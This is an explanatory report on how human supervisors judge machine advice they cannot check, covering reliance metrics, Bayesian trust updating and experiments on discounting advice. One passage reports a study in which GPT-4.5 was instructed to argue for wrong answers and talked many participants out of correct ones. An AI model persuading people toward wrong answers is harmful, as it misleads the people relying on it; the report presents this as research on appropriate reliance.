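# Machine advice that its human supervisor cannot evaluate: why good advice is rejected and bad advice accepted

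## The supervisor, the adviser and the four possible outcomes

Air traffic controllers, doctors and stock planners often work with a machine that recommends what to do, but they make the final decision and answer for the result. Some of the recommendations look strange to a competent professional. In a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, for example, an OpenAI reasoning model reviewed the records of a patient already treated in an emergency department. It suggested that a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, could explain the illness. A doctor thinking only about the heart would have had little reason to expect that answer, but it was correct, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

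Suppose that doctor had received the suggestion in the middle of a shift. The doctor could not tell from the word "lupus" on a screen whether the suggestion was good, because a wrong diagnosis from the same model would have looked much the same. The doctor could therefore err by dismissing a correct suggestion or by acting on a wrong one. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, were already writing about this problem in the 1980s, when the machines were plant controllers and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists).

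In this report, the supervisor, or operator, is the person who receives the advice, decides whether to follow it and is responsible for the result. The adviser is the machine that recommends an answer or an action. It may be an expert system, a model trained on data or a language model.

### Two models of the same task

An operator and an adviser can disagree without either having made a slip, and a diagram from the expert-system years helps to explain why. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, starts with a person controlling some process, reading its displays and working its controls. The person carries a mental model of the task: an internal picture of what causes what, what state things are in and what would count as a good result. Sheridan then adds a decision aid, which answers questions and gives advice. The aid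 contains a computer model of the same process, in the form of equations, perhaps, or if-then rules. (The aid could equally be human. One of Sheridan's examples is a coach shouting from the side at an athletic event.)

In the diagram, the operator and the aid exchange only questions and answers, so their models are never compared directly. Each may also have measurements that the other lacks. A recommendation can therefore surprise the operator either because she lacks evidence that the aid has, or because she has the same evidence but hasn't drawn the same conclusion. For example, a doctor who is surprised by a diagnosis of lupus because she hasn't seen the old records needs to be told what is in them. A doctor who has read every page and drawn nothing from them needs an argument for the diagnosis. An observer can't tell from their surprise which kind of help each doctor needs.

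Sheridan also separated how much a model "knows" from whether it is right. He measured knowledge by how far expectations concentrate on a few possibilities. With sixteen possible states and no idea which is true, uncertainty is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. An operator who gives one state a probability of a half and two others a quarter each has 1.5 bits of uncertainty left, and so has 2.5 bits of knowledge. That number would stay the same if the true state were one of the thirteen that the operator had ruled out. For the match with reality Sheridan used a second quantity, calibration, which compares a model's probabilities p with reference probabilities q. One version is

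C = Σ q log(q / p)

where a larger C means a worse match, and where C becomes infinite if the operator has given zero probability to something that the reference allows. The reference can be the truth, or it can be the other party's model. An operator and an adviser can thus both be confident and badly calibrated to each other, and the size of the disagreement tells neither of them who is mistaken.

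Sheridan restricted mental models to the process, its surroundings and the objectives. An operator who takes advice also needs a mental model of the adviser: what data it uses, which cases it handles well and where it tends to fail. An operator can have a good model of the task and a poor one of the adviser, or the reverse. A doctor who knows little about lupus may know from experience that the adviser is reliable on autoimmune disease, while a doctor who knows lupus thoroughly may have no idea how the adviser arrived at that diagnosis. Advice lies outside the operator's mental model of the task when that model neither predicts the recommendation nor offers a way to check it. The operator can then judge the advice only by using their model of the adviser.

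### Why a better machine is harder to supervise

A year before Sheridan's report, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this situation follows from the reasons for automating. Her paper, *Ironies of Automation* (1983), was about process plants and flight decks.

A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. To do this, the operator has to know what proper working looks like. That is a practical difficulty in some processes, such as a batch process whose variables must follow a set path over time, where it takes special training or special displays. But if someone can specify the decisions completely, a computer will make them faster than a person, take more dimensions into account and apply more exact criteria. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor then "has been given an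 impossible task". The operator cannot repeat the work in time to check it, and can only judge at a higher level whether the computer's decisions look acceptable. That judgement is a poor standard, because the company brought in the computer on the grounds that human judgement was not good enough for these decisions.

She saw one solution. If a person must monitor the details, the computer has to use methods and criteria that the person can understand, and work at a speed the person can follow, even where these are not technically the most efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees cannot trace back through the decision to find where the disagreement starts. The designer either gives up some of the performance that justified the machine or accepts that the operator cannot check it. The operator remains responsible either way, a position that David Woods, another human-factors researcher,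 called a double bind.

The problem gets worse over time. According to Bainbridge, people build up knowledge of a process by using that knowledge and seeing the results, and they recall it easily only if they use it often. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. As the machine takes over the work, the operator's mental model of the task weakens, and that model is the only independent check on the machine's advice. Checking also takes effort. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with computer assistance because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

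The argument is reasoning backed by scattered studies, and it is strongest where checking an answer means doing the work again. Many answers are easier to check than to find. A doctor who would never have thought of lupus can still order blood tests for it. A stock planner told to order four hundred units of something that usually sells fifty has no such test, because the outcome arrives months later and depends partly on luck. "Impossible" is therefore too strong for the doctor's case but about right for the planner's. On the other hand, Bainbridge had in mind computers that follow explicit rules, which an engineer with enough time could compare with the output, whereas a model trained on data has no such list of rules.

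The difference in ability from which her argument starts can now be very large. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that a system Microsoft described in October 2026 was right on 83.2% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials. The cases were simulated, and nobody examined a patient. The system was wrong in about 17 cases in 100, so a supervising doctor could have been right against it in at most 17. Given the two averages, the system must have been right against the doctor at least 3.8 times as often as the reverse. A doctor who overruled it at every disagreement would therefore do a great deal of harm, while one who never overruled it would let through up to 17 errors per 100 cases that a doctor might have caught. To do better than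 either policy, the doctor has to be able to tell in which disagreements the system is wrong.

### Four outcomes

Sorting cases by whether the adviser is correct and whether the operator goes along gives four outcomes.

| | The advice is correct | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator accepts** | Correct acceptance | Overreliance |
| **Operator rejects** | Underreliance | Correct rejection |

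A supervisor relies on advice appropriately when each decision is either a "correct acceptance" or a "correct rejection". In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) call the same four outcomes correct adherence, wrong adherence, wrong overriding and correct overriding. These terms all describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude towards the adviser. An operator who distrusts a system may still follow it because there is no time to do anything else.

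Some simple bookkeeping follows from the table. For yes-or-no decisions, Schoeffer and colleagues write the adviser's accuracy as correct adherence plus wrong overriding (all the cases where the advice was right) and the final accuracy as correct adherence plus correct overriding. Subtract one from the other and correct adherence drops out:

final accuracy − adviser's accuracy = correct overriding − wrong overriding

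So a person improves on the machine only by overruling a greater number of its mistakes than of its correct answers. This is hard when the machine is usually right, because correct recommendations then greatly outnumber wrong ones and even a low rate of mistaken rejections adds up. The condition is stricter when there are more than two options, because a doctor who correctly rejects one diagnosis must still find the right one.

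### Measuring what the operator does with advice

The crudest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the operator's final answer matches the adviser's. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example with ten yes-or-no decisions, where the adviser is right in seven and the operator follows seven of its recommendations and rejects three, so the agreement rate is 70%. The operator gets all ten decisions right if the seven recommendations followed are the correct ones, but only four right if they include all three wrong ones.

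*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) points out that agreement is also a flawed measure of reliance because it counts cases in which the operator would have given the same answer unaided. If a doctor had already thought of lupus before the AI suggested it, her answer matches the advice but does not rely on it. The remedy comes from judge-advisor studies, psychological experiments on advice between people, in which the participant answers before seeing the advice and again afterwards.

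For numerical estimates this procedure yields the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A planner expects to sell 100 units, the adviser forecasts 200, and the planner settles on 130. The planner moved 30 of the 100 units between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 30/100, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means the planner ignored the advice, 0.5 means splitting the difference, and 1 means adopting the advice fully. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. It measures how far the planner moved toward the advice, regardless of how good the advice was. The weight would be 0.3 whether sales turned out to be 110, which means the planner moved too far, or 190, which means the planner moved much too little.

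For answers that are simply right or wrong, Schemmer and colleagues define two rates:

relative AI reliance = (cases where the operator switched to the correct advice) / (cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice correct)

relative self-reliance = (cases where the operator kept the correct first answer) / (cases where the first answer was correct and the advice wrong)

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and an ideal operator scores 1 on each. They exclude cases where the operator's first answer matches the advice. Overreliance is therefore narrower here than in the table, because accepting wrong advice counts only if the operator's first answer was right. Schoeffer and colleagues note two drawbacks of the procedure: people outside the laboratory seldom commit to an answer before they see the advice, and someone who has committed may cling to that answer.

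The two rates mean little unless read together. In the experiment that introduced them, participants who saw advice without explanations scored about 30% on the first and 72% on the second. They therefore switched to the adviser's answer in about 30% of the disagreements where it was right and 28% of those where it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong, but it mostly reflected a tendency to keep their own answers whether the advice was right or wrong.

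### A hundred cases

The same thing happens in a made-up example with easier numbers. An adviser is right in 80 of 100 cases. The operator accepts 60 of the 80 correct recommendations and 15 of the 20 wrong ones.

The operator accepts 75% of the correct advice (60 of 80 pieces) and 75% of the wrong advice (15 of 20). Accepting each piece at random with a 75% probability would do as well on average. The operator therefore has no discrimination, which is the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice.

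The 60 correct recommendations that the operator accepted count as right answers. The 20 correct ones that the operator rejected and the 15 wrong ones that the operator accepted count as errors. In the remaining 5 cases, the operator rejected wrong advice. Suppose the operator's own answer was right in 3 of them. The pair then scores 63. If the operator had always followed the adviser, the score would have been 80.

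The operator overruled the machine 25 times, which gained 3 cases and lost 20. Someone watching might well have been impressed, because the operator intervened often and caught a quarter of the machine's mistakes.

The arithmetic is not peculiar to these numbers. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, an analysis that dates from the expert-system era despite its later online date, take an adviser that is right 70% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time unaided. The user accepts half of the advice, without discrimination. After a rejection there is less time left to solve the problem, so the user's accuracy falls to 40%. Together they are right with probability

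0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.55

which is worse than either of them alone. A moderate ability to discriminate, with the user accepting 70% of correct advice and 30% of wrong advice, raises the figure to 0.66. That beats the unaided user and still falls short of obeying the machine. Another of their cases does better. Here the user cannot judge the adviser at all but can predict, 70% of the time, whether their own answer will be right, and hands over only when they expect to fail. The result is 0.74. Knowing the limits of one's own model can do the work of knowing the adviser's.

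Lehner and colleagues go further and argue that we should assume the supervisor cannot discriminate between good and bad advice until shown otherwise. Any other assumption, they argue, implies that the weaker problem solver can correct the stronger one before working on the problem. This argument does not cover cases where the operator has seen something the adviser has not, or where an answer is hard to find but easy to test. But it rightly places the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the supervisor can discriminate. They add that this ability can improve, citing a 1987 experiment by Lehner and Zirk in which even a rudimentary understanding of how an expert system worked could improve performance dramatically.

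### Readiness to accept and the ability to discriminate

The operator in the hundred cases could change in two independent ways. One is general readiness, or how often the operator accepts advice, and the other is discrimination, or how well the operator tells correct advice from wrong. If readiness rises to 90% for correct and wrong advice alike, and the operator's own answers are as good as before, the score rises from 63 to about 73, even though the operator is no better at judging advice. If the operator instead still accepts 75 recommendations but chooses them perfectly, the rejections cover all 20 wrong recommendations and only 5 correct ones. If the operator's own answer is right in three-fifths of those 20 cases, as it was in the 5 cases where the operator originally rejected wrong advice, the score is 75 + 12 = 87, which beats the adviser's 80.

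Sheridan had suggested a way to graph this distinction, borrowed from signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise. He wanted to plot how often people predict their own success when they succeed against how often they predict it when they fail. The same graph works for advice, with the acceptance rate for correct advice on the vertical axis and the rate for wrong advice on the horizontal. An operator who starts accepting more advice of both kinds moves along the diagonal from bottom left to top right, while one who gets better at telling correct advice from wrong moves away from the diagonal towards the top left corner. The operator in the example is on the diagonal, accepting 75% of correct advice and 75% of wrong advice.

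*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns the distinction into quantities that researchers can calculate from an experiment. The older descriptions, following too much advice or too little, don't identify the problem when a person accepts advice in the wrong cases. The same experiment can seem to support both descriptions. If a person with an adviser does better than the person alone but worse than the adviser alone, the person seems to follow too little advice. Yet researchers often find that most of the errors in such experiments came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that the person follows too much.

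Their reliance level counts only disagreements. It is the probability that the final answer is the adviser's, given that the adviser's answer differs from the person's own:

γ = Pr(final answer = adviser's answer | adviser's answer ≠ own answer)

They then compare four scores. The baseline is the score of the better of two fixed policies, always following the adviser or always following oneself. The benchmark is the score an ideally rational decision-maker would get by choosing between the two answers case by case, using all the available information. The constrained benchmark is the score the same decision-maker would get if it had to accept advice as often as the real person did and could choose only in which cases to accept it. The fourth is the real person's score. The drop from the benchmark to the constrained benchmark is the *reliance loss*, which comes from accepting advice too often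 or too seldom overall. The drop from the constrained benchmark to the real person's score is the *discrimination loss*. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the baseline and the benchmark, to show how large they are relative to the most that combining person and machine could have gained.

In the hundred cases, the baseline is 80. A decision-maker who always knew which of the two answers was right would accept all 80 correct recommendations and reject the recommendation in the 12 cases where only the operator was right, for a benchmark of 92. If limited to 75 acceptances, the same decision-maker would score 87. The operator scored 63, which is 29 below the benchmark. Of those 29 cases, 5 were lost by accepting too few recommendations and 24 by choosing the wrong ones to accept.

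Real data can look like this too. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with an adviser about as accurate as themselves. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations did not help because they led people to accept too much advice. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people accepted advice more often than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance very little and that nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss. The method somewhat favours that result. Because every question is unique, the main calculation treats the better answer as knowable in each case, which sets a high ceiling and makes the failure to reach it look large. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a coarser method that avoids this, and report that their conclusions held.

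A second reanalysis looks at an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which the machine was far better at the task than the people it advised. People were so rarely right when the machine was wrong that even the ideal decision-maker did barely better than someone who always followed the machine, so no interface could have made the person and machine together much better than the machine alone.

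The two losses need different remedies. An operator who accepts too little because they underestimate the adviser may need only its track record. In the hundred cases, learning that the adviser is right 80% of the time could raise the score from 63 to 80, if the operator then stopped overruling it. The track record alone cannot raise the score above 80, because it applies equally to all hundred cases. To do better, the operator needs information that differs between right and wrong recommendations.

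## How people judge advice they cannot check

A doctor who can order a blood test to check a machine's diagnosis will soon have evidence about whether it is right. Often there is no test, or no time for one. The operator can then only judge the advice by how plausible the answer seemed before the machine recommended it and how reliable the machine seems.

A recommendation is evidence about both the situation and the system that gives the advice. A driver who crossed a bridge this morning, and then sees no bridge there on the navigation system's map, will doubt the map and start to doubt the system. Probability theory gives a rule for how much to revise each belief, but an operator who follows it can still reject correct advice and accept wrong advice.

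### One recommendation, two beliefs

Bayes' rule multiplies how likely each possibility seemed before the evidence by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This shifts probability from possibilities that predicted the evidence badly to those that predicted it well.

Suppose there are n options and one of them is right. Before seeing any advice, the operator believes with probability p that the option the machine will recommend is right. She cannot tell whether the machine is reliable, but believes with probability r that it is. A reliable machine picks the right option with probability a, and otherwise is equally likely to pick any of the wrong ones. An unreliable machine picks at random.

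If the option is right, the probability that the adviser names it is

H = ra + (1 − r)/n

and if the option is wrong, the probability is

M = r(1 − a)/(n − 1) + (1 − r)/n

Bayes' rule then gives the operator's new belief in the option:

new belief = pH / [pH + (1 − p)M]

The denominator is the overall probability, as she saw things beforehand, that the machine would name this option. It appears again in the rule for her trust in the adviser:

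new trust = r[pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)/(n − 1)] / [pH + (1 − p)M]

The bracket in the numerator is the probability that a reliable adviser would have named this option, again given her beliefs before the advice. An unreliable adviser names it with probability 1/n whatever the truth is. As long as a reliable adviser does better than chance, trust falls when p is below 1/n, rises when p is above 1/n and stays the same when they are equal. She therefore has two reasons to doubt advice that she thought unlikely, because it starts from a low p and it lowers her trust in the adviser.

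### The same advice, two operators

Two doctors use the same machine to choose among four diagnoses. Both think it is reliable with probability 0.7, that a reliable machine is right 95% of the time, and that an unreliable one picks at random. The probability that the machine names a given diagnosis is then H = 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.74 if that diagnosis is right, and M = 0.7 × 0.05/3 + 0.3 × 0.25 ≈ 0.087 if it is wrong. The machine is about 8.5 times as likely to name a diagnosis if it is right as if it is wrong, so its recommendation is fairly strong evidence.

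The first doctor has a favourite, at 90%. She gave the diagnosis that the machine recommends 2%, and the other two 4% each. Her new belief in the recommended diagnosis is

0.02 × 0.74 / (0.02 × 0.74 + 0.98 × 0.087) ≈ 0.15

Her trust in the machine drops from 0.70 to about 0.25. Her favourite still stands at 78%, so she rejects the advice.

The second doctor has no view and gives each diagnosis 25%. The same calculation raises her probability for the advised diagnosis to 74% and leaves her trust at exactly 0.70, so she accepts the advice. The table adds two more doctors, one who had ruled the diagnosis out and one who already favoured it.

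| Belief in the diagnosis before the advice | Belief after | Trust after (0.70 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.13 |
| 2% | 15% | 0.25 |
| 25% | 74% | 0.70 |
| 90% | 99% | 0.89 |

All four doctors saw the same word on the screen. If the machine was right, the doctor at 2% relied on it too little, and if it was wrong, the doctor at 25% relied on it too much, even though both used the same rule and neither was careless.

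Much of the first doctor's resistance comes from her loss of trust. If she had known that the machine was reliable, she would have ended at 54%, and if she had known it was picking at random, she would have stayed at 2%. Her belief is the average of those two figures, weighted by her revised trust: 0.25 × 0.54 + 0.75 × 0.02 ≈ 0.15. If she had kept her trust at 0.70 despite the surprise, her belief would have been 38%.

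The second doctor has the opposite problem. She has no expectations about what the machine will recommend, so no recommendation can change her trust in it. If the machine is the kind that picks at random, three in four of its recommendations are wrong, but she would keep accepting them, with her trust fixed at 0.70, until someone told her how the patients had fared.

### Possibilities with no probability at all

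In 1984, Sheridan noticed the special case shown in the top row of the table. If an operator initially gives a hypothesis zero credibility, no amount of evidence can raise that credibility through Bayesian updating, because when p = 0 the numerator of the formula is zero, whatever H is.

Starting at 2% rather than 0% makes a large difference when several machines agree. Suppose the doctor at 2% consults a second and then a third machine of the same description, all with independent errors. If all three name the same diagnosis, her belief rises from 2% to 15%, then to 60%, then to 93%. The doctor at 0% stays there. She has to attribute the agreement to bad machines, so she trusts each of them less.

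Few doctors would call lupus impossible, so one who gives it zero probability has probably never considered it, like the doctor who is thinking only about the heart. Bayes' rule divides probability among the options already listed and has no step for adding another. So when advice lies outside the operator's mental model of the task, she has to add to her list of options as well as weigh the advice correctly. A bare recommendation might prompt her to do that, since it names the missing option, but she can just as easily dismiss it as a malfunction.

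### When this way of judging serves the operator, and when it costs her

The first doctor is being reasonable, not stubborn, when she keeps her own favourite. If her probabilities are well calibrated, her favourite is right in about 78 of 100 cases like hers, and the surprising recommendation is right in about 15.

The rule will mislead her if her estimates are wrong, and she cannot tell from the arithmetic that they are. Suppose she trained in a place where the disease was rare, and the diagnosis she puts at 2% accounts for 20% of such patients in her present hospital. The recommendation is then right 68% of the time, but she still treats it as 15%. Or suppose her estimate of the machine is out of date, and it is now much more reliable than she thinks. Then the true figure is 54%, and she should accept the recommendation, though only narrowly.

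Advice can raise the score only when it differs from what the operator was going to do anyway, and those are the cases in which the rule lowers trust in the machine. The lower trust carries over to the next patient. If the first doctor has no view about that patient, she will give the machine's diagnosis a probability of about 42% instead of 74%, because the machine earlier gave a surprising diagnosis that may well have been correct.

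The second doctor's best policy is to accept the advice, as long as 0.70 is a fair estimate of the machine's reliability. She will still be wrong in 26 cases out of 100, with no way to know in advance which ones. If 0.70 is too high, she will be wrong more often.

A machine's agreement can make a person too confident. The doctor who already favoured the diagnosis should go from 90% to 99% only if the machine's errors are independent of hers. If both relied on the same misleading scan, its agreement is much weaker evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who combines private information with a machine's recommendation, perhaps imperfectly, and the overlap between the two is central to the model. Part of the effect of AI assistance in this analysis is the value of the machine's information beyond what the person already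 has. The paper uses the term correlation neglect for treating overlapping evidence as if it were separate. An operator who makes this mistake will be most confident in wrong advice when she and the machine are wrong for the same reason.

### Do people rate a source by whether it agrees with them?

An economic theory of media bias from the 2000s uses the calculation in the table. Readers who cannot verify a report will rate its source higher when the report confirms what they expected. This is rational, because accurate sources agree with well-founded expectations more often than inaccurate ones do. But it gives a newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy a motive to tell its readers what they already believe.

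Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026), in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, tested whether people consider the quality of advice when they use it. Their 307 participants guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of ten, in which either six or seven were green and the rest blue. A computerised adviser named a colour. It was equally likely to be perfect (always right) or defective (right half the time). Participants knew all of this, but they learned which kind of adviser they had only at the end of the round. Before then, after their first guess, they could pay a small price for the same adviser's advice about a second ball.

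This is the doctors' problem with two options. With seven green balls, a participant who hears "green" should raise her trust from 0.50 to 0.58, and one who hears "blue" should lower it to 0.38. The participant who hears "blue" should still guess blue, because it has a 56% probability of being correct.

People's guesses roughly matched the theory. They tended to follow the advice, and followed it more readily when it named the likelier colour. But their trust in the adviser hardly changed. Among the 99 participants who rated their trust directly, it was only 4.8 percentage points higher after expected advice than after surprising advice in the seven-green version, compared with about 21 points under Bayes' rule. In the six-green version there was no significant difference. About half gave the same rating whichever colour the adviser named. Participants also bought further advice equally often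 after expected and surprising advice, although in the seven-green version further advice from an adviser that had just said "blue" was worth nothing.

Taken alone, this result counts against half of the model, because people used the advice to revise their answer but did not judge the adviser by how well the advice fit their expectation. However, participants had unusually little at stake. Their expectation was a printed fact about a jar, which they had no reason to defend, and the researchers did not pay them for rating the adviser accurately. Results differ when the expectation is the person's own opinion. Bregolin and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Schoar and Sun in which people rated financial advice significantly higher when it matched the investment strategy they already thought best.

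Repeated agreement also seems to affect how much people trust an adviser. In Pescetelli and Yeung's *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), when participants received no feedback, the trust they reported depended on how often an adviser agreed with them and showed no effect of the adviser's accuracy. The changes in their confidence after advice did reflect accuracy as well as agreement, so they were picking up some cue to accuracy. When participants received feedback, agreement still affected their trust, although it should not have, because they could then see the adviser's record for themselves.

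The direction of the effect looks sound where people have their own opinions, but its size can be far from what Bayes' rule prescribes. A single surprise may harm a machine's reputation less than the doctors' example implies, while a long run of disagreement probably harms it more, even when the machine is right.

### Learning from outcomes

Feedback ought to correct most of this. By Bayes' rule, the first doctor's trust in the machine rises from 0.25 to 0.90 if she learns that the surprising diagnosis was right, and falls to 0.13 if she learns that it was wrong.

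*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much people's trust in an advisor can depend on learning whether its advice was right. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an advisor and answered those again. In the first two experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. For the first four conversations, the researchers instructed it to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to side with the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so the always-wrong assistant did no worse.

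The design helps explain that result. In the first two experiments, the assistant agreed with the participant in two of the four opening conversations and disagreed in the other two, whether it was right or wrong. A participant who could judge the assistant only by agreement therefore saw the same record in every condition. A contradiction or weak argument in the conversations might have revealed the bad assistant, but evidently this did not happen often enough to change the result.

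The first experiment, in which participants did get feedback, shows the effect of the other half of the model, the operator's prior belief. For each extra ten points of initial confidence in an answer, the odds that the assistant would talk the participant out of it fell by about 11%. The fifth question was one that the participant had felt unsure about, with an average confidence of 21%, and on it even the assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of people. These rates may overstate the everyday danger, because the assistant was instructed to win the argument, unlike a wrong adviser in ordinary use. Feedback in ordinary use is also slower and less clear than in the experiment, which displayed the correct answer after each conversation.

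### Evidence counts for less when someone else found it

In the Bayesian account, an operator discounts advice because it is implausible or because she distrusts its source. People also seem to discount information simply because someone else gathered it. In *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon et al., 2026), pairs of people drew balls from an urn, and a partner's draw was exactly as informative as one's own. In an experiment with 292 adults, participants gave their partner's information 41% less weight than their own even when they sat next to the partner and watched the draws, so they did not have to trust the partner's report.

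The 41% may not apply to machines, because the partner was a person and the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Still, the result suggests that increasing operators' trust in an adviser may not remove all of their resistance to its advice.

### One weight for every case

When the advice is a number, such as a sales forecast, Bayes' rule becomes a weighted average. Suppose that the operator's estimate and the machine's are both unbiased, that their errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, and that the typical sizes of those errors are s and t. The best weight of advice (how far to move towards the machine's figure) is then

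s² / (s² + t²)

If the operator is usually off by 10 units and the machine by 20, the weight on the machine's advice should be 10²/(10² + 20²), or 0.2. If the operator is usually off by 20 and the machine by 10, it should be 0.8. The right weight therefore changes from case to case, depending on what the operator knows.

People do not seem to change the weight they give an algorithm's advice very much. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong studied forecasters who sometimes had relevant information that the algorithm lacked. They proposed that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using a constant weight whether or not they have such information worth using. They call this naïve advice weighting. In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products while looking at an algorithm's predictions. The researchers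 confirmed a bias towards naïve advice weighting and found that it raised prediction error by between 20% and 61%.

Splitting the difference between one's own forecast and an algorithm's can lead to both kinds of error. In a made-up example, an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units for each of two products. For the first, the planner knows that a local school has just ordered 80 more, which the algorithm has no record of, so she predicts 180. For the second, she has only a hunch and predicts 140. She averages her prediction with the algorithm's each time, so her final forecasts are 140 and 120. If the products sell 180 and 100, her first forecast is 40 too low because she followed the algorithm where she knew better, and her second is 20 too high because she departed from it for no good reason. Her average weight of 0.5 on the algorithm's advice would make her look like a balanced user of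 advice, but telling her to trust the algorithm more would improve the second forecast and worsen the first.

The planner's mistake is to ignore a difference between cases that she already has the information to see. The first doctor instead gave the machine less credit because its answer surprised her. Yaniv and Milyavsky, whom Bregolin and colleagues cite, did find that people neglect the pieces of advice furthest from their own view.

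She may have no way to tell that the school's order is private information. She can't know whether the algorithm already takes the order into account unless she knows which features it uses. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. Prediction error fell by 25%. Participants got better at deciding how to depart from the algorithm, although they still couldn't follow its reasoning or check its answer.

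A third experiment tested a way to prevent the averaging. The researchers steered participants away from weighing two complete forecasts against each other and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's figure. Error fell by 34%. For the planner, this means starting from 100 both times, adding 80 for the school and adding nothing for the hunch, which gets both products right. The method depends on the planner judging fairly well what her private information is worth. If she overestimates the school's order, her whole error goes into the forecast. The method also doesn't protect her when the algorithm is wrong about the features it does use, because she starts from its number.

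## Why correct advice is rejected

Even an operator who follows Bayes' rule will reject some correct advice. In experiments, people reject more of it than the rule would explain, even when the advice is unremarkable and the adviser is at least as good as they are.

### Knowing one's own reasons

*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) illustrates its procedure with a question about the year the Suez Canal opened. A student answers 1905. Later she sees the question again on a computer, with her own answer and another student's answer of 1830, and is asked for a final answer. The canal opened in 1869, so the midpoint of these two poor guesses is off by less than two years.

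Yaniv gave 30 students fifteen questions of this kind and paid them a bonus for accurate final answers. The advice came from a pool of answers by similar students and was slightly better than their own, with an average error of about 50 years compared with 56. Yet the average weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5. At a weight of 0.27, the student with the Suez question would settle on 1885, which is 16 years off.

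People give someone else's opinion less weight than their own, a habit that Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) named egocentric discounting in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. *Seeking advice*, a later paper, calls it the most consistent finding in research on how people use advice. Yaniv attributes it to people knowing their own reasons but not the adviser's. A student who dates an event to 1905 can recall why she chose that year but doesn't know why someone else chose 1830, so her own answer seems better supported to her.

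Vanity or reluctance to change an answer might also explain the result. Yaniv doubted both, because the students typed their answers in private and didn't have to justify them. Students whose first answers suggested they knew less also gave advice more weight (0.33) than those who knew more (0.20), which fits a shortage of reasons for their own answers better than it fits vanity. But hidden reasons can't fully explain why people discount advice, because in the urn experiment by Conlon and colleagues, people discounted their partner's draws even when they had watched them.

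Underweighting advice does little harm between equals. The students got most of the benefit just from hearing a second opinion, and their average error fell from 56 years to 45 even with their low weights. Yaniv calculated that raising every student's weight on the advice by 0.17, the average shortfall, would have reduced the error by only another 3–6%, which was not statistically significant.

Giving advice too little weight does more harm when the adviser is much better than the operator. Yaniv cites a study by Lim and O'Connor in which forecasters gave their own forecast about twice the weight of a statistical one, so the statistical forecast got about a third. In the earlier example, the operator is usually off by 20 units and the machine by 10. Giving the machine's figure the best weight, 0.8, would leave her with a typical error of about 9. Giving it a weight of one third would raise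 that to about 14, so she would do better to use the machine's figure alone.

*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* defends the habit of taking too little advice. People in these experiments would earn more by taking more of it, but in the rest of their lives trusting too easily can seriously harm them. This is a fair point about advice from strangers, but it is less persuasive for a planner who can look up her forecasting program's long record.

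### Advice that is far from the first answer

Yaniv then varied how far the advice was from the student's own answer. In an experiment with 48 students, the computer picked advice from a pool of real answers that was near the student's first answer, at a middle distance or far from it (on average 24, 50 and 94 years away). The students gave the advice these weights:

| | Near | Middling | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
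| Students who knew more | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Students who knew less | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The more knowledgeable students gave advice less weight the further it was from their own estimates, which is called the distance effect. Distant advice still moved their estimates further. They gave a weight of 0.17 to advice 94 years away, a shift of about 16 years, and a weight of 0.33 to advice 24 years away, a shift of about 8.

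The effect may have been reasonable for these students. Their first answers were off by about 35 years on average, so advice 94 years away from their own answer was probably wrong. The Bayesian account predicts the same thing, and it also fits the pattern in the table, because the students who knew less had no firm expectation for the advice to contradict.

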